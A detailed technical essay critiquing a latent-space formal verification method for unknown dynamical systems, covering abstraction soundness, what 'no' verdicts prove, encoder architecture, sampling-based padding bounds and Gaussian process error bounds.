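Each search takes time proportional to the size of the product, which is at most the size of the graph times the size of the automaton. The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, though Yordanov and Belta write that this limit is rarely reached in practice. They save time by building the automata once and reusing them each time they split cells.

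One of their examples is a model of three genes that inhibit one another. They ask which starting concentrations guarantee that the system will oscillate, with one protein repeatedly reaching high levels. This question needs the general method because no reach-avoid formula can express endless oscillation. The computation took less than 20 minutes with three variables, but they consider their method unsuitable for high-dimensional systems because the number of cells grows quickly as splitting proceeds.

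The formula □n_unsafe, "always safe", gives different verdicts on the graph of the worked example. Its automaton has a single accepting state and no move on a label that lacks n_unsafe, so a good path must end in a cycle of safe cells. The graph has only three such cycles, the self-loops on [2, 3), [3, 4) and [4, 5). Those three cells are "unknown" because each also has a path to q_u. All other cells, including those in the old goal, are "no" because their trajectories eventually leave the domain at the bottom, which counts as a failure.

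A fixed point gives the same "no" cells without an automaton, but the set has to shrink instead of grow. It starts as all the safe cells, and each round removes every cell that has no successor left in the set. When the set stops shrinking, only the three cells with self-loops are left. *Nonuniform abstractions, refinement and controller synthesis with novel BDD encodings* (2018) uses both kinds of fixed point, under the names "smallest" and "greatest", to search for controllers.

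In reality, only the trajectory from 3.5 stays safe forever. The cell [3, 4) therefore contains both outcomes again, while the answer for [2, 3) and [4, 5) should be "no". The loop on [2, 3) prevents a "no" for "always safe" because it is a spurious good path, just as it prevented a "yes" for reach-avoid, where it was a spurious bad path.

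## What a "no" proves about the real system

In Reed and colleagues' latent-space method, only a yes cell comes with a proof about the real system. Every path from a no cell fails on the graph, but the labels used to judge paths are deliberately pessimistic, so some safe states are labeled unsafe and some goal states are not labeled as goals. A real trajectory can therefore succeed even when every path that matches it fails.

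### Caution in one direction

Extra arrows in the abstraction can't create a false verdict. Both "yes" and "no" are claims about all the paths from a cell, and extra arrows only add paths, so an unnecessary arrow can at most turn a "yes" or a "no" into an "unknown". A false verdict can come from the labels, though, because a label that makes success harder to prove also makes failure easier to prove.

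In *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) choose every label so that a "yes" can be trusted. They enlarge each obstacle's image in the latent space until, with high confidence, it contains every point to which an unsafe state maps. They shrink the goal to the points to which only goal states map. They also shrink the latent domain and treat everything outside it as a single unsafe state that the system can never leave. Because their software works with a grid of boxes, they mark a box as unsafe if it touches an enlarged obstacle, and as goal only if it lies entirely inside the reduced goal.

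Any of these steps can produce a "no" for a successful start. The simplest case is a starting cell that touches an enlarged obstacle. Every path from it fails at step 0, even if most of the states that map to that cell are far from the obstacle.

A small system shows how far this can go. It has two coordinates, x in [0, 6) and y in [0, 1), and moves by the rule

x(k+1) = max(x(k) − 1, 0)
y(k+1) = y(k).

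The goal is x < 1. The obstacle covers x from 2 up to 3, only where y is below 0.25. Suppose the encoder keeps x and drops y, and the cells are the six intervals of width 1. Each trajectory that starts at x ≥ 2 is in the interval [2, 3) at exactly one step. If y is below 0.25 at that step, the trajectory is inside the obstacle. Otherwise it misses the obstacle and reaches the goal.

Unsafe states map into the cell [2, 3), so the published rule marks the whole cell as unsafe. That cell and the three above it become "no" cells, although three quarters of the states in these four cells reach the goal safely. Every cell has exactly one arrow, and that arrow is correct, so the error comes entirely from the labels.

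### The six-dimensional experiment

Something similar happened in one of Reed and colleagues' experiments. The system has three coordinates, each between −1 and 1, and three more that are nonlinear functions of them. The encoder compresses all six coordinates to two. The goal is for the first three coordinates to come within 0.2 of zero. The obstacle covers [0.3, 0.6] in the first coordinate, [−0.7, −0.3] in the second and [−0.25, 0.25] in the third.

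Every cell is a yes cell when the obstacle is removed, so a trajectory can fail only by hitting the obstacle. Reed and colleagues plot several real trajectories and report that some pass through the obstacle in the latent space but miss it in the original space. They attribute this to enlarging the unsafe regions.

One such trajectory refutes the claim that all trajectories from "no" cells violate the property. While it is inside the enlarged obstacle, its encoded state lies in a "no" cell, yet it still reaches the goal safely. We can't tell from a few plotted trajectories how common such cases are, and in some "no" cells every state may fail.

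An early 2026 version of the paper warns that a "no" cell does not establish a violation, but the October 2026 version describes "no" cells as states that "can never satisfy" the property. This is true of the graph, where the states are cells and no path from a "no" cell satisfies the property. *Data-Driven Approximate Abstraction for Black-Box Piecewise Affine Systems* (2018) defines its corresponding set in the same way, as the states from which no trace is accepted. But if "states" is taken to mean states of the real system, the experiment contradicts the October version's description.

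The October version also calls the method "conservative in identifying" the cells that get a "no". A conservative method usually gives a verdict too rarely, but this one gives "no" too often. None of this makes the paper's correctness theorem wrong, since it covers only "yes" verdicts.

### How to get a sound "no"

A "no" that holds for the real system takes no new theory. The soundness theorem works for any formula, so the analyst can apply it to ¬φ. If every path from a cell satisfies the translation of ¬φ, then every trajectory from that cell violates φ. For the reach-avoid property, pushing the negation inwards gives

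¬(¬p_unsafe U p_goal) = p_unsafe R ¬p_goal,

and replacing the negated proposition gives

p_unsafe R n_goal.

A path satisfies this formula if every cell it visits, up to and including the first surely unsafe one, is surely outside the goal. If the path never enters a surely unsafe cell, every cell it visits must be surely outside the goal.

The published "no" comes instead from negating the translated formula, n_unsafe U p_goal, which gives

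¬n_unsafe R ¬p_goal.

Here a cell counts as unsafe when it is merely not surely safe, and as outside the goal when it is merely not surely inside. On a cell to which both safe and unsafe states map, ¬n_unsafe is true and p_unsafe is false. The two checks therefore need different labels:

| | Published "no" | Sound "no" |
|---|---|---|
| A cell counts as unsafe if | an unsafe state may map to it | only unsafe states map to it |
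| A cell counts as goal if | only goal states map to it | a goal state may map to it |
| Leaving the latent domain counts as | failure | possible success |

Reed and colleagues already have the necessary labels, the "surely inside" and "surely outside" propositions of their extension to general LTL formulas. (These hold with a stated confidence, so a sound "no" carries a confidence level just as a "yes" does.)

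For reach-avoid, the calculation again grows a set of cells. The set starts with every cell that lacks the label n_goal, including q_u, the state for everything outside the latent domain. Each round adds every cell that lacks p_unsafe and has at least one successor in the set. When the set stops growing, it contains every cell from which success cannot be ruled out, and the cells outside it are the sound "no" cells. These were all "no" cells under the published check too, and the "yes" cells are unchanged, so the change only moves some cells from "no" to "unknown".

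Cauchi and colleagues handle the same asymmetry in noisy systems with two labellings. One under-approximates the regions and gives a lower bound on the probability of success. An upper bound requires the second, which over-approximates the regions.

When the labels are exact, a single labelling is enough. *A Formal Verification Approach to the Design of Synthetic Gene Networks* (2011) checks a formula and its negation on a graph whose cells follow the borders of the regions. This guarantees that no trajectory from the violating region satisfies the formula. *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression* (Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues, 2022) also cuts cells along the regions' borders. It does so in the full state space, so each cell is entirely inside or entirely outside a region. Cutting the latent space more carefully can't make the labels exact, because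 a safe state and an unsafe one may share the same latent point.

### Leaving the latent domain

Jackson and colleagues also treat everything outside the domain X as unsafe, which is correct in their setting. They look for starting states from which the system satisfies the formula without leaving X, so leaving X is a real failure. They use no encoder, so the border of X is exact.

The border is not exact in the latent space. Reed and colleagues shrink the latent domain, so a state inside X can map outside that domain, and its trajectory may still reach the goal. If the real system never leaves X, every path that enters q_u is either spurious or matches a trajectory that is still inside X.

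The sound check handles this without a special rule. The label of q_u is empty, so it doesn't contain n_goal, and a path that enters q_u before reaching a surely unsafe cell can't support a "no".

This can turn correct "no" verdicts into unknowns. In the earlier example x(k+1) = 2x(k) − 3.5, with the goal below 1 and the unsafe region from 7 up, the cells [4, 5), [5, 6) and [6, 7) had "no" verdicts, and every trajectory from them does fail. But all three have paths to q_u that don't go through [7, 8), the only surely unsafe cell, so all three become unknown. This happens because q_u combines the states from 8 up, which are unsafe, with the states below −2, which are in the goal. If the analyst gives the upper states their own node and labels it unsafe, all three verdicts are "no" again.

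The equivalent in a latent space would be a separate node for points so far out that no state in X maps to them. If the specification counts leaving X as a failure, reaching that node definitely violates it. Points that may or may not be images of states in X have to stay with q_u.

### What the encoder can no longer distinguish

In the example with the dropped coordinate, the cell [2, 3) is not surely unsafe, because states with y ≥ 0.25 also map to it. The sound check therefore labels no cell "no", and the four cells from [2, 3) up become "unknown". This is correct, because each contains starts that succeed and starts that fail. Finer intervals wouldn't help, because every value of x still occurs with every value of y. The analyst could get a yes or no for every state with an encoder that kept y and a cell border at y = 0.25.

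If a linear encoder lowers the dimension and the obstacle stays clear of the edge of the domain, no latent point is surely unsafe. The states that share a latent point fill a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat set, cut off only where the domain ends. Because that set reaches the edge, it includes at least one state outside the obstacle.

The obstacle in the six-dimensional experiment does not touch the edge in any of the three underlying coordinates. The learned encoder is nonlinear, so the argument does not strictly apply, and the encoder may have some surely unsafe points. If it has none, every "no" cell in that experiment would become "unknown", because hitting the obstacle is the only way to fail.

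A "no" is more likely to be true of the real system in the robot's case. The robot's position determines its 24 range readings, so an encoder that in effect recovers the position would send only unsafe states to the middle of an obstacle's image. The analyst would have to exclude impossible combinations of position and readings, but Reed and colleagues already do something similar when they use known kinematic relations between the coordinates to sample a region. Some cells near the edge of an obstacle would still be unknown. Reed and colleagues plot two real trajectories that start in the same cell, one safe and one unsafe, so neither "yes" nor "no" would be true of that cell.

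### When one state has many possible runs

A deterministic system has only one trajectory from a given starting state, so "violates" has only one meaning for that state. With noise or a choice of inputs, a state has many possible runs, and "the system violates φ" can mean that every run violates φ or only that some run does. Suppose a robot in gusty wind hits a wall on one run in a hundred. It does not satisfy "always safe", because of that one run, but it doesn't satisfy the negation either, because the other ninety-nine runs are safe.

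A sound "no" proves that every run violates the formula. To show that some run violates it, the analyst needs one real run that fails. A failing path on the graph isn't enough, since it may not correspond to any real run.

The same gap exists in a deterministic system when the verdict covers a whole cell, because a cell contains many starting states. If a simulation from one of them hits the obstacle, the cell cannot correctly be labeled "yes", but labeling it "no" would still require proof that all the others fail.

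Adding probabilities changes what a "no" means. Jackson and colleagues study a system with a finite set of actions and noisy measurements, where a typical requirement is that the probability of success exceed some threshold p. For each cell they compute lower and upper bounds on that probability. The lower bound assumes the worst action at every step and the least favourable probabilities within the computed intervals, and the upper bound assumes the best of both. The cell is a yes cell if the lower bound is above p, a no cell if the upper bound is at most p, and unknown otherwise. A "no" therefore means that no choice of actions would raise the probability of success above p, though some runs may still succeed. For example, if p is 0.95 and the upper bound is 0.9, the verdict is "no", but up to nine runs in ten may succeed.

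"Unknown" also changes meaning when a controller chooses the actions. Suppose that from some cell one action certainly leads to the goal and another certainly leads into an obstacle. The lower bound is 0 and the upper bound is 1, so the verdict for that cell is "unknown". No amount of data would change this, because the outcome depends on which action the controller takes.

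## What an encoder does to dynamics and regions

The soundness theorem takes the arrows and labels of the abstraction as given. An encoder makes both harder to get right, because it can map states with different successors, or in different regions, to the same latent point.

### Several possible next points

Reed and colleagues define the latent dynamics by going back to the full space, taking one step there and encoding the result. For a latent point z:

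1. Take the pre-image of z, which is the set X_z of all states x with h(x) = z.
2. Move each of these states one step, from x to f(x).
3. Encode the results. The set g(z) contains h(f(x)) for every x in X_z.

The latent state then obeys

z(k+1) ∈ g(z(k)),

a rule they call inclusion dynamics. Their example is a linear system with two coordinates,

x⁺ = x + y
y⁺ = 0.1x − y,

where the plus sign marks the next value and the encoder keeps only the sum z = x + y. Adding the two equations gives z⁺ = 1.1x. The next latent value therefore depends on x alone, and x can't be recovered from the sum.

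If x and y can be any real numbers, so can z⁺, whatever z is. An abstraction would then need an arrow from every cell to every other. Bounds on the state make the example more informative. With x and y both in [−1, 1], the current z limits x, and x limits z⁺:

| z | Possible x | Possible z⁺ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−1, 1] | [−1.1, 1.1] |
| 0.5 | [−0.5, 1] | [−0.55, 1.1] |
| 1.5 | [0.5, 1] | [0.55, 1.1] |
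| 2 | 1 | 1.1 |

Only the state (1, 1) has the sum 2, so the latent point z = 2 has a single successor. Many states have the sum 0, so the next value from z = 0 is almost unconstrained.

The state (1, 1) also shows a problem at the edge of the domain. It moves to (2, −0.9), which is outside the square but encodes to 1.1, the same value as the state (0.6, 0.5) inside it. An abstraction based only on this value would miss the exit. Reed and colleagues therefore redefine the encoder to send every state outside X to a point outside the latent domain. This makes the encoder discontinuous at the border of X. If only some of the states that encode to z leave X, g(z) can then be disconnected even when f is continuous.

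### When one next point is enough

Reed and colleagues relate the size of g(z) to the system's minimal realisation, the smallest number of parameters needed to reconstruct the observations exactly. If the latent space is a correct minimal realisation, g(z) contains a single point, but it may contain many if the latent space has fewer dimensions. Their three-dimensional test system is minimal, so compressing it to two coordinates must lose information. Their six-dimensional system adds the redundant coordinates cos x₃, cos θ and sin θ, where θ = (π/7) cos x₃. Its minimal realisation still has three dimensions, and the encoder again maps the system to two.

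Falling below the minimal number doesn't always make the dynamics set-valued, though. In the linear example, replace the sum by

z = (1 + √1.1)x + y,

which is roughly 2.05x + y. A short calculation gives z⁺ = √1.1 · z, or about 1.05z. One number now predicts its own future exactly, although nobody could reconstruct x and y from it. States that share a latent point still share one after the step, and that is all single-valued dynamics require.

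Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider require a faithful model to make prediction agree with encoding and to keep different states distinct. This encoder meets only the first condition. They note that older theories of abstraction, for decision processes and for causal models, allow information to be lost. Verification can also tolerate the loss, as long as the requirement doesn't depend on what was lost. The goal x ≥ 0.5 does depend on it, because states with x = 0.3 and states with x = 0.7 both map to the latent point z = 1.5, so no label for that point can be exact. A good encoder for verification has to keep the dynamics predictable and the regions separate, and the best encoder for one of these purposes may be poor for the other.

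### The network

The encoder is an input-convex neural network, meaning each of its outputs is a convex function of the input. All weights after the first hidden layer are nonnegative, and every activation function is convex and increasing. These constraints preserve convexity from layer to layer, because a nonnegative combination of convex functions is convex, and so is an increasing convex function of a convex function.

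Reed and colleagues add three conditions:

- Activations are strictly increasing. They suggest softplus, the function ln(1 + eᵗ).
- The first layer and every skip layer are injective, meaning that they never send two inputs to the same output. A skip layer feeds the original input directly into a later layer.
- Every weight matrix has full rank.

Softplus maps different numbers to different outputs, whereas ReLU, the more common activation, replaces every negative number with zero and so can merge regions that were far apart. In the robot's encoder, a skip layer joins at the layer of width 512, which is easily wide enough for 26 inputs.

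The conditions are meant to make every pre-image X_z connected, or in one piece. If f is continuous, g(z) is then connected too, and the regression that learns it doesn't have to bridge gaps.

### Five loss terms

Training fits three networks together: the encoder h, a decoder, and a provisional latent dynamics network. The last of these takes a latent point and returns a ball, with a centre and a radius, that should contain the possible next points. The loss is a weighted sum of five terms:

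1. The distance by which the encoded next state falls outside the predicted ball, or zero if it is inside.
2. The radius of the ball. Without this term an enormous ball would satisfy the first.
3. The distance between the state x and the decoder's reconstruction of it.
4. The standard loss of a variational autoencoder, which treats the encoding as random during training and keeps its distribution close to a chosen one.
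5. The difference between the distance of two states in the full space and the distance of their encodings, each measured with its own weights.

On the linear example, the first two terms would favour the encoder 2.05x + y over x + y, because the former's balls can have radius zero. An encoder that sends every state to the same point would do just as well on these two terms, because prediction is then trivially perfect. The other three terms are meant to prevent this collapse.

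If the encoder collapsed, mapping goal states and other states to the same point, no cell would qualify as surely goal. The model checker then couldn't prove that the system reaches the goal, but it wouldn't give a false guarantee either. The guarantees don't depend on how well training went, because the proof doesn't use the decoder or the ball-valued network, and the trained encoder is an ordinary deterministic function. Training the robot's encoder took 10,000 data points and less than nine minutes.

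### Are the pre-images connected?

The connectedness lemma is false as stated. Consider

u(t) = softplus(t) + softplus(−t) + 0.1t,

which falls until t is about −0.2 and rises from there. It takes every value above its minimum twice. For example, u(0.5) and u(−0.92) are both about 1.50. Now let the encoder map three inputs to two outputs:

h(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (u(x₁), u(x₂) + u(x₃)).

A permitted network computes this function. Its first layer turns the three inputs into six numbers, x₁, −x₁, x₂, −x₂, x₃ and −x₃, and is injective. After softplus, the second layer adds the numbers in pairs, and a skip layer contributes 0.1 times each input. That gives u(x₁), u(x₂) and u(x₃). The last layer keeps the first and adds the other two. Negative weights occur only in the first layer, where the rules allow them, and every matrix has full rank. (A further softplus before the last layer would change the values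 but not the argument.)

Suppose the first latent coordinate is 1.50. Then x₁ is either 0.5 or −0.92. For any value of the second latent coordinate above its minimum, the possible pairs (x₂, x₃) form a closed curve. The pre-image is therefore two separate copies of that curve, one at each value of x₁.

The published proof contains an error in the step that rotates coordinates. The first layer maps the inputs to a flat subspace, which the proof rotates to line up with the axes before applying the activation to each coordinate. But the activation acts on the original coordinates, and the order matters. For a single input, the first layer produces the line of points (t, −t), which softplus bends into a curve that a straight line can cross twice. The proof has a second gap where it adds the skip layer. Both softplus(−t) and 0.5t are one-to-one, but their sum is U-shaped.

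Reed and colleagues also offer a practical test: if the matrix of the encoder's partial derivatives has rank n_p, the latent dimension, then under the architectural conditions the pre-images are connected. This test would reject the encoder above, whose matrix loses rank where x₁ is about −0.2. But it doesn't settle the matter inside a bounded domain. Take

h(x₁, x₂) = u(x₁) + softplus(x₂) + 0.1x₂

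on the square [−1, 1]². The derivative with respect to x₂ is always positive, so the rank is right everywhere. The states in the square with h = 2.85 nevertheless form two arcs, one with x₁ below about −0.70 and the other with x₁ above about 0.29. The rest of the curve that joins them lies outside the square.

A disconnected pre-image can give disconnected dynamics. If every step of the three-input system adds 0.3 to x₁ and leaves the other coordinates unchanged, the states with first latent coordinate 1.50 move to 1.62 or 1.42, but nowhere in between. Reed and colleagues remark that their regression also works when g(z) is disconnected, because the prediction then becomes a connected set that covers all the pieces. Cells in the gap receive transitions that no state follows. These transitions can't create a false verdict, but they mainly leave more cells unknown. The proof of their error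 bound uses connectedness to describe g as a family of continuous functions, so it would have to start from the filled-in set instead.

None of this shows that the trained encoders have split pre-images, only that the architecture doesn't exclude them.

### Mapping the regions

The analyst also has to locate the goal, the obstacles and the domain in the latent space. For each region, the method encodes N random points and takes the convex hull of the encoded points, the smallest convex set containing them. It then pads the hull by a margin ε to allow for parts of the encoded region that the samples missed.

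The padded hull suits an obstacle because every unsafe state must map into it. A "yes" remains valid when obstacles are enlarged, but a "no" may be wrong. In Reed and colleagues' six-dimensional experiment, roughly 40% of the trajectories started in "no" cells hit the obstacle, and the rest reached the goal.

The goal needs the opposite treatment. Return to the encoder z = x + y on the square [−1, 1]², and let the goal be the corner where x and y are both at least 0.5. Goal states map to the interval [1, 2]. But the state (1, 0.2) is not in the goal and maps to 1.2, so a cell around 1.2 can't have the goal label. The method therefore maps everything in the domain that is not the goal, pads it, and removes it:

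- States with x below 0.5 map to values from −2 up to 1.5.
- States with x at least 0.5 and y below 0.5 map to values from −0.5 up to 1.5.

Only latent values of 1.5 and above are certain to be in the goal. With padding of 0.05, this threshold rises to 1.55. The non-goal states form an L-shape, and splitting it into two convex pieces keeps the hulls small. In a six-dimensional box, a goal that bounds three coordinates leaves six convex non-goal pieces, two for each bounded coordinate.

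An early 2026 version of the paper states that the encoder maps every convex set to a convex set, and that the unpadded hull therefore lies inside the true image. Making each output a convex function doesn't guarantee this. The map from (x, y) to (x, x² + y) has convex components but turns the square into a curved strip. It sends two corners to (−1, 2) and (1, 2), but no state in the square maps to their midpoint, (0, 2). A permitted network can bend a set in the same way.

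The labels remain correct despite this mistake. The padded hull contains the image whether or not the image is convex. An unpadded hull that is too large may give the goal label to latent points to which no state maps, but this is harmless because the method has already removed every point to which a non-goal state maps. The mistake again makes the approximation less tight. More samples bring the hull closer to the convex hull of the image, but any hollow in the image stays filled in.

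### The confidence level

Each padded hull contains its region's image with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the samples, and the experiments use δ = 0.01. Reed and colleagues give the labels of a state x a confidence of (1 − δ)^(|AP| − |L(x)|), where the exponent is the number of propositions that are false at x. With two propositions per region, exactly one of which is true, the exponent equals the number of regions. The confidence for a goal and one obstacle is therefore about 98%.

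This count is too low when a region's complement has several pieces. The six-dimensional experiment needs over-approximations of the obstacle and of six non-goal pieces. A long trajectory can pass near any of them, so all seven over-approximations must hold at once. If each fails with probability at most 1%, the confidence is at least 93%. Making up the shortfall takes little extra padding, because the padding depends only logarithmically on δ. If the draw succeeds, the labels are right for every state and every step, so the confidence doesn't decline as trajectories get longer.

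### How much padding do the samples justify?

The padding rests on a theorem by Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the encoder, and cover the boundary of the region with D balls of radius ε/(2L). Let Λ be the smallest probability, over all points of the boundary, that a single sample lands within ε/(2L) of the point. Then the hull padded by ε contains the whole image with probability at least

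1 − D(1 − Λ)ᴺ.

With that probability, every covering ball has a sample within ε/(2L) of its centre. That sample is then within ε/L of every boundary point in the ball. Encoding stretches distances by a factor of at most L, so the encoded sample is within ε of each of those boundary points once they are encoded.

These balls are in the input space, which for the robot has 26 dimensions. If samples are uniform over a ball of radius 1, a smaller ball of radius ρ catches at most a fraction ρ²⁶ of them. Solving for ε gives an expression with the exponent 1/26. Reed and colleagues instead bound the padding by

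ε = L · [ v(n_x) / (N · v(n_p)) · ln( (4L√n_x)^(n_x) / δ ) ]^(1/n_p),

where n_x and n_p are the dimensions of the full and latent spaces and v(n) is the volume of the unit ball in n dimensions. Here the exponent is 1/n_p, or 1/2 for the robot. The experiments use 200,000 samples per region. For L = 1 and δ = 0.01, the two readings give these paddings for that number and for a larger one:

| Samples | Printed formula, exponent 1/2 | Original theorem, exponent 1/26 |
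|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.00025 | at least 1.5 |
| 500,000 | 0.00016 | at least 1.4 |

The two paddings differ by a factor of several thousand, and neither is usable. The larger one is worthless because a single sample does better. Encoding the centre of the unit ball and padding by L gives a region that contains the entire image with certainty. Reducing the theorem's padding to 0.1 would take about 10³⁶ samples.

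A simple encoder shows that the smaller padding is wrong in general. Let h keep only the first two of the 26 coordinates. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, and it maps the unit ball onto a disc of radius 1. But hardly any points of a 26-dimensional ball project close to the edge of this disc. A uniform sample lands farther than s from the centre with probability (1 − s²)¹³. Among 500,000 samples, the farthest typically reaches only about 0.80, and the chance that any sample gets beyond 0.9 is about one in five thousand. The hull therefore almost certainly misses a rim at least 0.1 wide, which is hundreds of times the printed padding.

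The printed formula treats the samples as if they covered the two-dimensional image with a density that never falls below a fixed level. In the example the density drops to zero at the rim, precisely where the hull needs samples. (The formula also leaves a factor of 1/ε out of its count of covering balls, but correcting that would only about double the result.)

The true requirement in this example is roughly 0.2, far below the theorem's figure. Lew and colleagues also observed smaller errors in a two-dimensional test than their bound predicts. *Estimating the Convex Hull of the Image of a Set* (2023) notes that the earlier bounds do not explain the method's good empirical results, and derives new ones for regions with smooth boundaries when all samples are drawn on the boundary. Boundary sampling would hardly help for the two-coordinate projection, where the farthest of 500,000 samples would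 reach about 0.82 instead of 0.80.

### Sampling only what can occur

In their experiments, Reed and colleagues use known kinematic relations to draw only feasible states instead of sampling a 26-dimensional ball. In the six-dimensional system, sin θ and cos θ are computed from the same x₃, so no sample has both near 1. The robot's feasible states form a roughly two-dimensional set.

This largely justifies the exponent of 1/2. A small ball around a point on a two-dimensional sheet contains a share of the samples proportional to the square of its radius, so the exponent depends on the dimension of the sheet. It is a coincidence that the latent space also has two dimensions. For the six-dimensional system, whose feasible states depend on three free coordinates, the exponent should be 1/3 even though the encoder has two outputs.

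The constants still have to change. If the robot's positions filled a disc of radius 1, the original theorem with 500,000 samples would require padding of about 0.02 times the Lipschitz constant of the map from position to latent point. This is a hundred times the printed figure, but small enough to be useful. However, the map has no Lipschitz constant where a range reading jumps. An analyst could divide the room into pieces on which the readings vary continuously, then sample and pad each piece separately.

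Even for the encoder alone, the analysis needs a value for the Lipschitz constant L. Lew and colleagues show how to recover this constant for a ReLU network from sampled gradients, with a stated confidence. Their argument requires a function made of finitely many linear pieces, so it doesn't apply to a softplus network. For a plain chain of layers, multiplying the norms of the weight matrices gives a safe but usually very loose upper bound.

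The theorem also requires every boundary point of the region's image to be the image of a boundary point of the region. The encoder (u(x₁), u(x₂) + u(x₃)) violates this condition on a cube around the origin, because the smallest value of u(x₁) occurs in the interior. The remedy given by Lew and colleagues is to sample the whole region, as the experiments do, and count the balls needed to cover all of it.

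Convexity would also allow a bound without random sampling. Over a box, a convex function has its maximum at a corner, and standard optimisation finds its minimum. A box in 26 dimensions has about 67 million corners, and a computer could evaluate a network of this size at all of them. The result would be a rectangle that certainly contains the box's image, but it would be coarser than a hull and include impossible combinations of readings. Reed and colleagues mention general-purpose network verifiers as another deterministic option that requires more computation.

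### From cells back to states

An analyst can find the verdict for a known starting state by encoding the state and looking up its cell. Describing all the states that belong to a "yes" cell is harder because it requires inverting the encoder.

Reed and colleagues search for a state x in X that minimises the distance between h(x) and a chosen latent point. The decoder supplies the starting guess, and the search stops as soon as h(x) falls inside the cell. This check is exact, so every state the search returns belongs to the cell, however poor the decoder's guess was.

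The search is not a convex optimisation problem in general, although the paper describes it as one. Convexity would guarantee that the search succeeds whenever a solution exists. With h = u and the target 1.50, the distance |u(t) − 1.50| is zero near t = −0.92 and t = 0.5, with a hump between them. A search that starts exactly at the top of the hump has no slope to follow, and any other start leads to only one of the two solutions. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that a cell is empty, and a successful one may miss a whole piece of the pre-image.

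For the complete set, one proposed method is to sample the pre-image and take a padded hull, as for regions. But the guaranteed starting states for a "yes" cell must lie inside the pre-image, and the hull can include states outside it. For example, the hull of the states near −0.92 and near 0.5 contains t = 0, which encodes to about 1.39 and may belong to an unknown cell. The other proposed method, a tool called PREMAP, meets the requirement by building a union of polytopes inside the pre-image.

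## Learning the latent transitions and bounding the error

The analyst may leave an arrow out of the graph only after proving that no state makes that transition. Because f is unknown, the proof must rely on the recorded state pairs and on assumptions about how f behaves between them. Gaussian process (GP) regression gives a prediction at every latent point, and a theorem bounds the error of that prediction.

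### Gaussian process regression

The method starts from a kernel κ(x, x′), a function that measures how closely the outputs at two inputs are related. Reed and colleagues use the squared exponential kernel. For a single input and a length scale of 1, it is

κ(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2),

which equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Suppose the data are m inputs x₁, …, x_m with outputs Y. Let K be the matrix with entries κ(xᵢ, xⱼ), and k(x) the vector with entries κ(x, xᵢ). The prediction at a new input x has the mean and variance

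μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ Y
σ²(x) = κ(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ k(x),

where σₙ² is the assumed variance of the measurement noise. The mean is a weighted sum of the outputs. The variance doesn't depend on the outputs at all, only on where the inputs lie.

As an example, take the function

f(x) = x³ e^(−x²/2) / √6

and suppose that we know its values only at −1, 0 and 1, where they are −0.248, 0 and 0.248. With no noise, (K⁻¹)Y comes to (−0.286, 0, 0.286), so the mean is

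μ(x) = 0.286 (κ(x, 1) − κ(x, −1)).

At x = 0.5 this gives 0.160, with σ = 0.134. The true value is 0.045, so the error is 0.115. At the three data points the error and σ are both zero. At x = 2, one unit beyond the data, σ rises to 0.72.

### The error bound

In the usual reading of GP regression, the unknown function is a random draw from a distribution defined by the kernel, and σ is a standard deviation. A proof about one particular system can't use this reading, because nobody drew f at random. The alternative is to assume that f belongs to the kernel's function space, known as its reproducing kernel Hilbert space. This space contains the weighted sums

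a₁κ(·, x₁) + a₂κ(·, x₂) + …

and their limits. The squared norm of such a sum is the sum of aᵢaⱼκ(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all i and j. A function that varies sharply over short distances has a large norm.

If B is at least the norm of f and the data contain no noise, then at every x

|μ(x) − f(x)| ≤ σ(x) √(B² − d*),

where d* is any number from 0 up to Yᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹Y. When σₙ is zero, the proof is short. The squared norm of f splits into the squared norm of μ, which is YᵀK⁻¹Y, and the squared norm of the remainder f − μ. The remainder is zero at every data point, and a function in the space with that property can't exceed σ(x) times its own norm. The same inequality holds when σₙ is positive.

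In the example, f has norm 1. With B = 1 and d* = 0, the bound at x = 0.5 is 0.134. Using the largest permitted d*, 0.142, lowers the bound to 0.124. Both bounds are slightly above the actual error of 0.115. Reed and colleagues suggest setting d* to 0, which is always safe.

There is no probability in this bound. It holds for any set of inputs, randomly chosen or not. With noisy measurements the corresponding result is weaker. Jackson and colleagues replace the square root with

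B + R √(2(Γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))),

where R limits the size of the noise and Γ limits how much the data can reveal about the function. They compute σ with σₙ² slightly above 1, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. They use it to put intervals on transition probabilities instead of drawing plain arrows.

### Deep kernels

A squared exponential kernel treats two inputs as related only if they are close together, which may suit the system badly. A deep kernel κ(ψ(x), ψ(x′)) passes both inputs through a neural network ψ and compares the results. Training adjusts ψ so that it maps inputs with similar system outputs to nearby points.

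Reed and colleagues train these networks on 10,000 state pairs, or 30,000 for the robot, but use only 1,000 pairs for the predictions. Solving the equations for μ takes time proportional to the cube of the number of pairs.

The error bound holds for any kernel, so overfitting the network doesn't directly invalidate it, but it does change the norm that B has to bound. If ψ sends two inputs with different outputs to the same point, no function in the deep kernel's space can match both outputs, so no B is large enough. The variance doesn't reflect this mismatch. When one of the two inputs is a noise-free data point, σ is zero at the other too.

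### The Inclusion GP

Ordinary GP regression predicts one output for each input, whereas a latent point z can have a whole set g(z) of next points. Reed and colleagues add an unobserved coordinate c, which selects one member of the set. A function g̃(z, c) then gives a single next point, and ordinary regression applies again. They call the result an Inclusion GP and construct it as follows:

1. Train a network ψ_c that assigns each full state x a value c = ψ_c(x) in a bounded set C, such as the interval [0, 1]. Train it together with the deep kernel's network, so that h(x) and c jointly predict the next latent point.
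2. Turn each state pair (xᵢ, xᵢ⁺) into a latent pair, with input (h(xᵢ), ψ_c(xᵢ)) and output h(xᵢ⁺).
3. Fit a separate GP to each coordinate of the output.
4. To predict from a new latent point z, where c is unknown, find the smallest and largest values of μ(z, c) over all c in C.
5. Widen this interval at both ends by the largest error bound over all c in C.

The resulting intervals, one for each latent coordinate, form a box that contains g(z).

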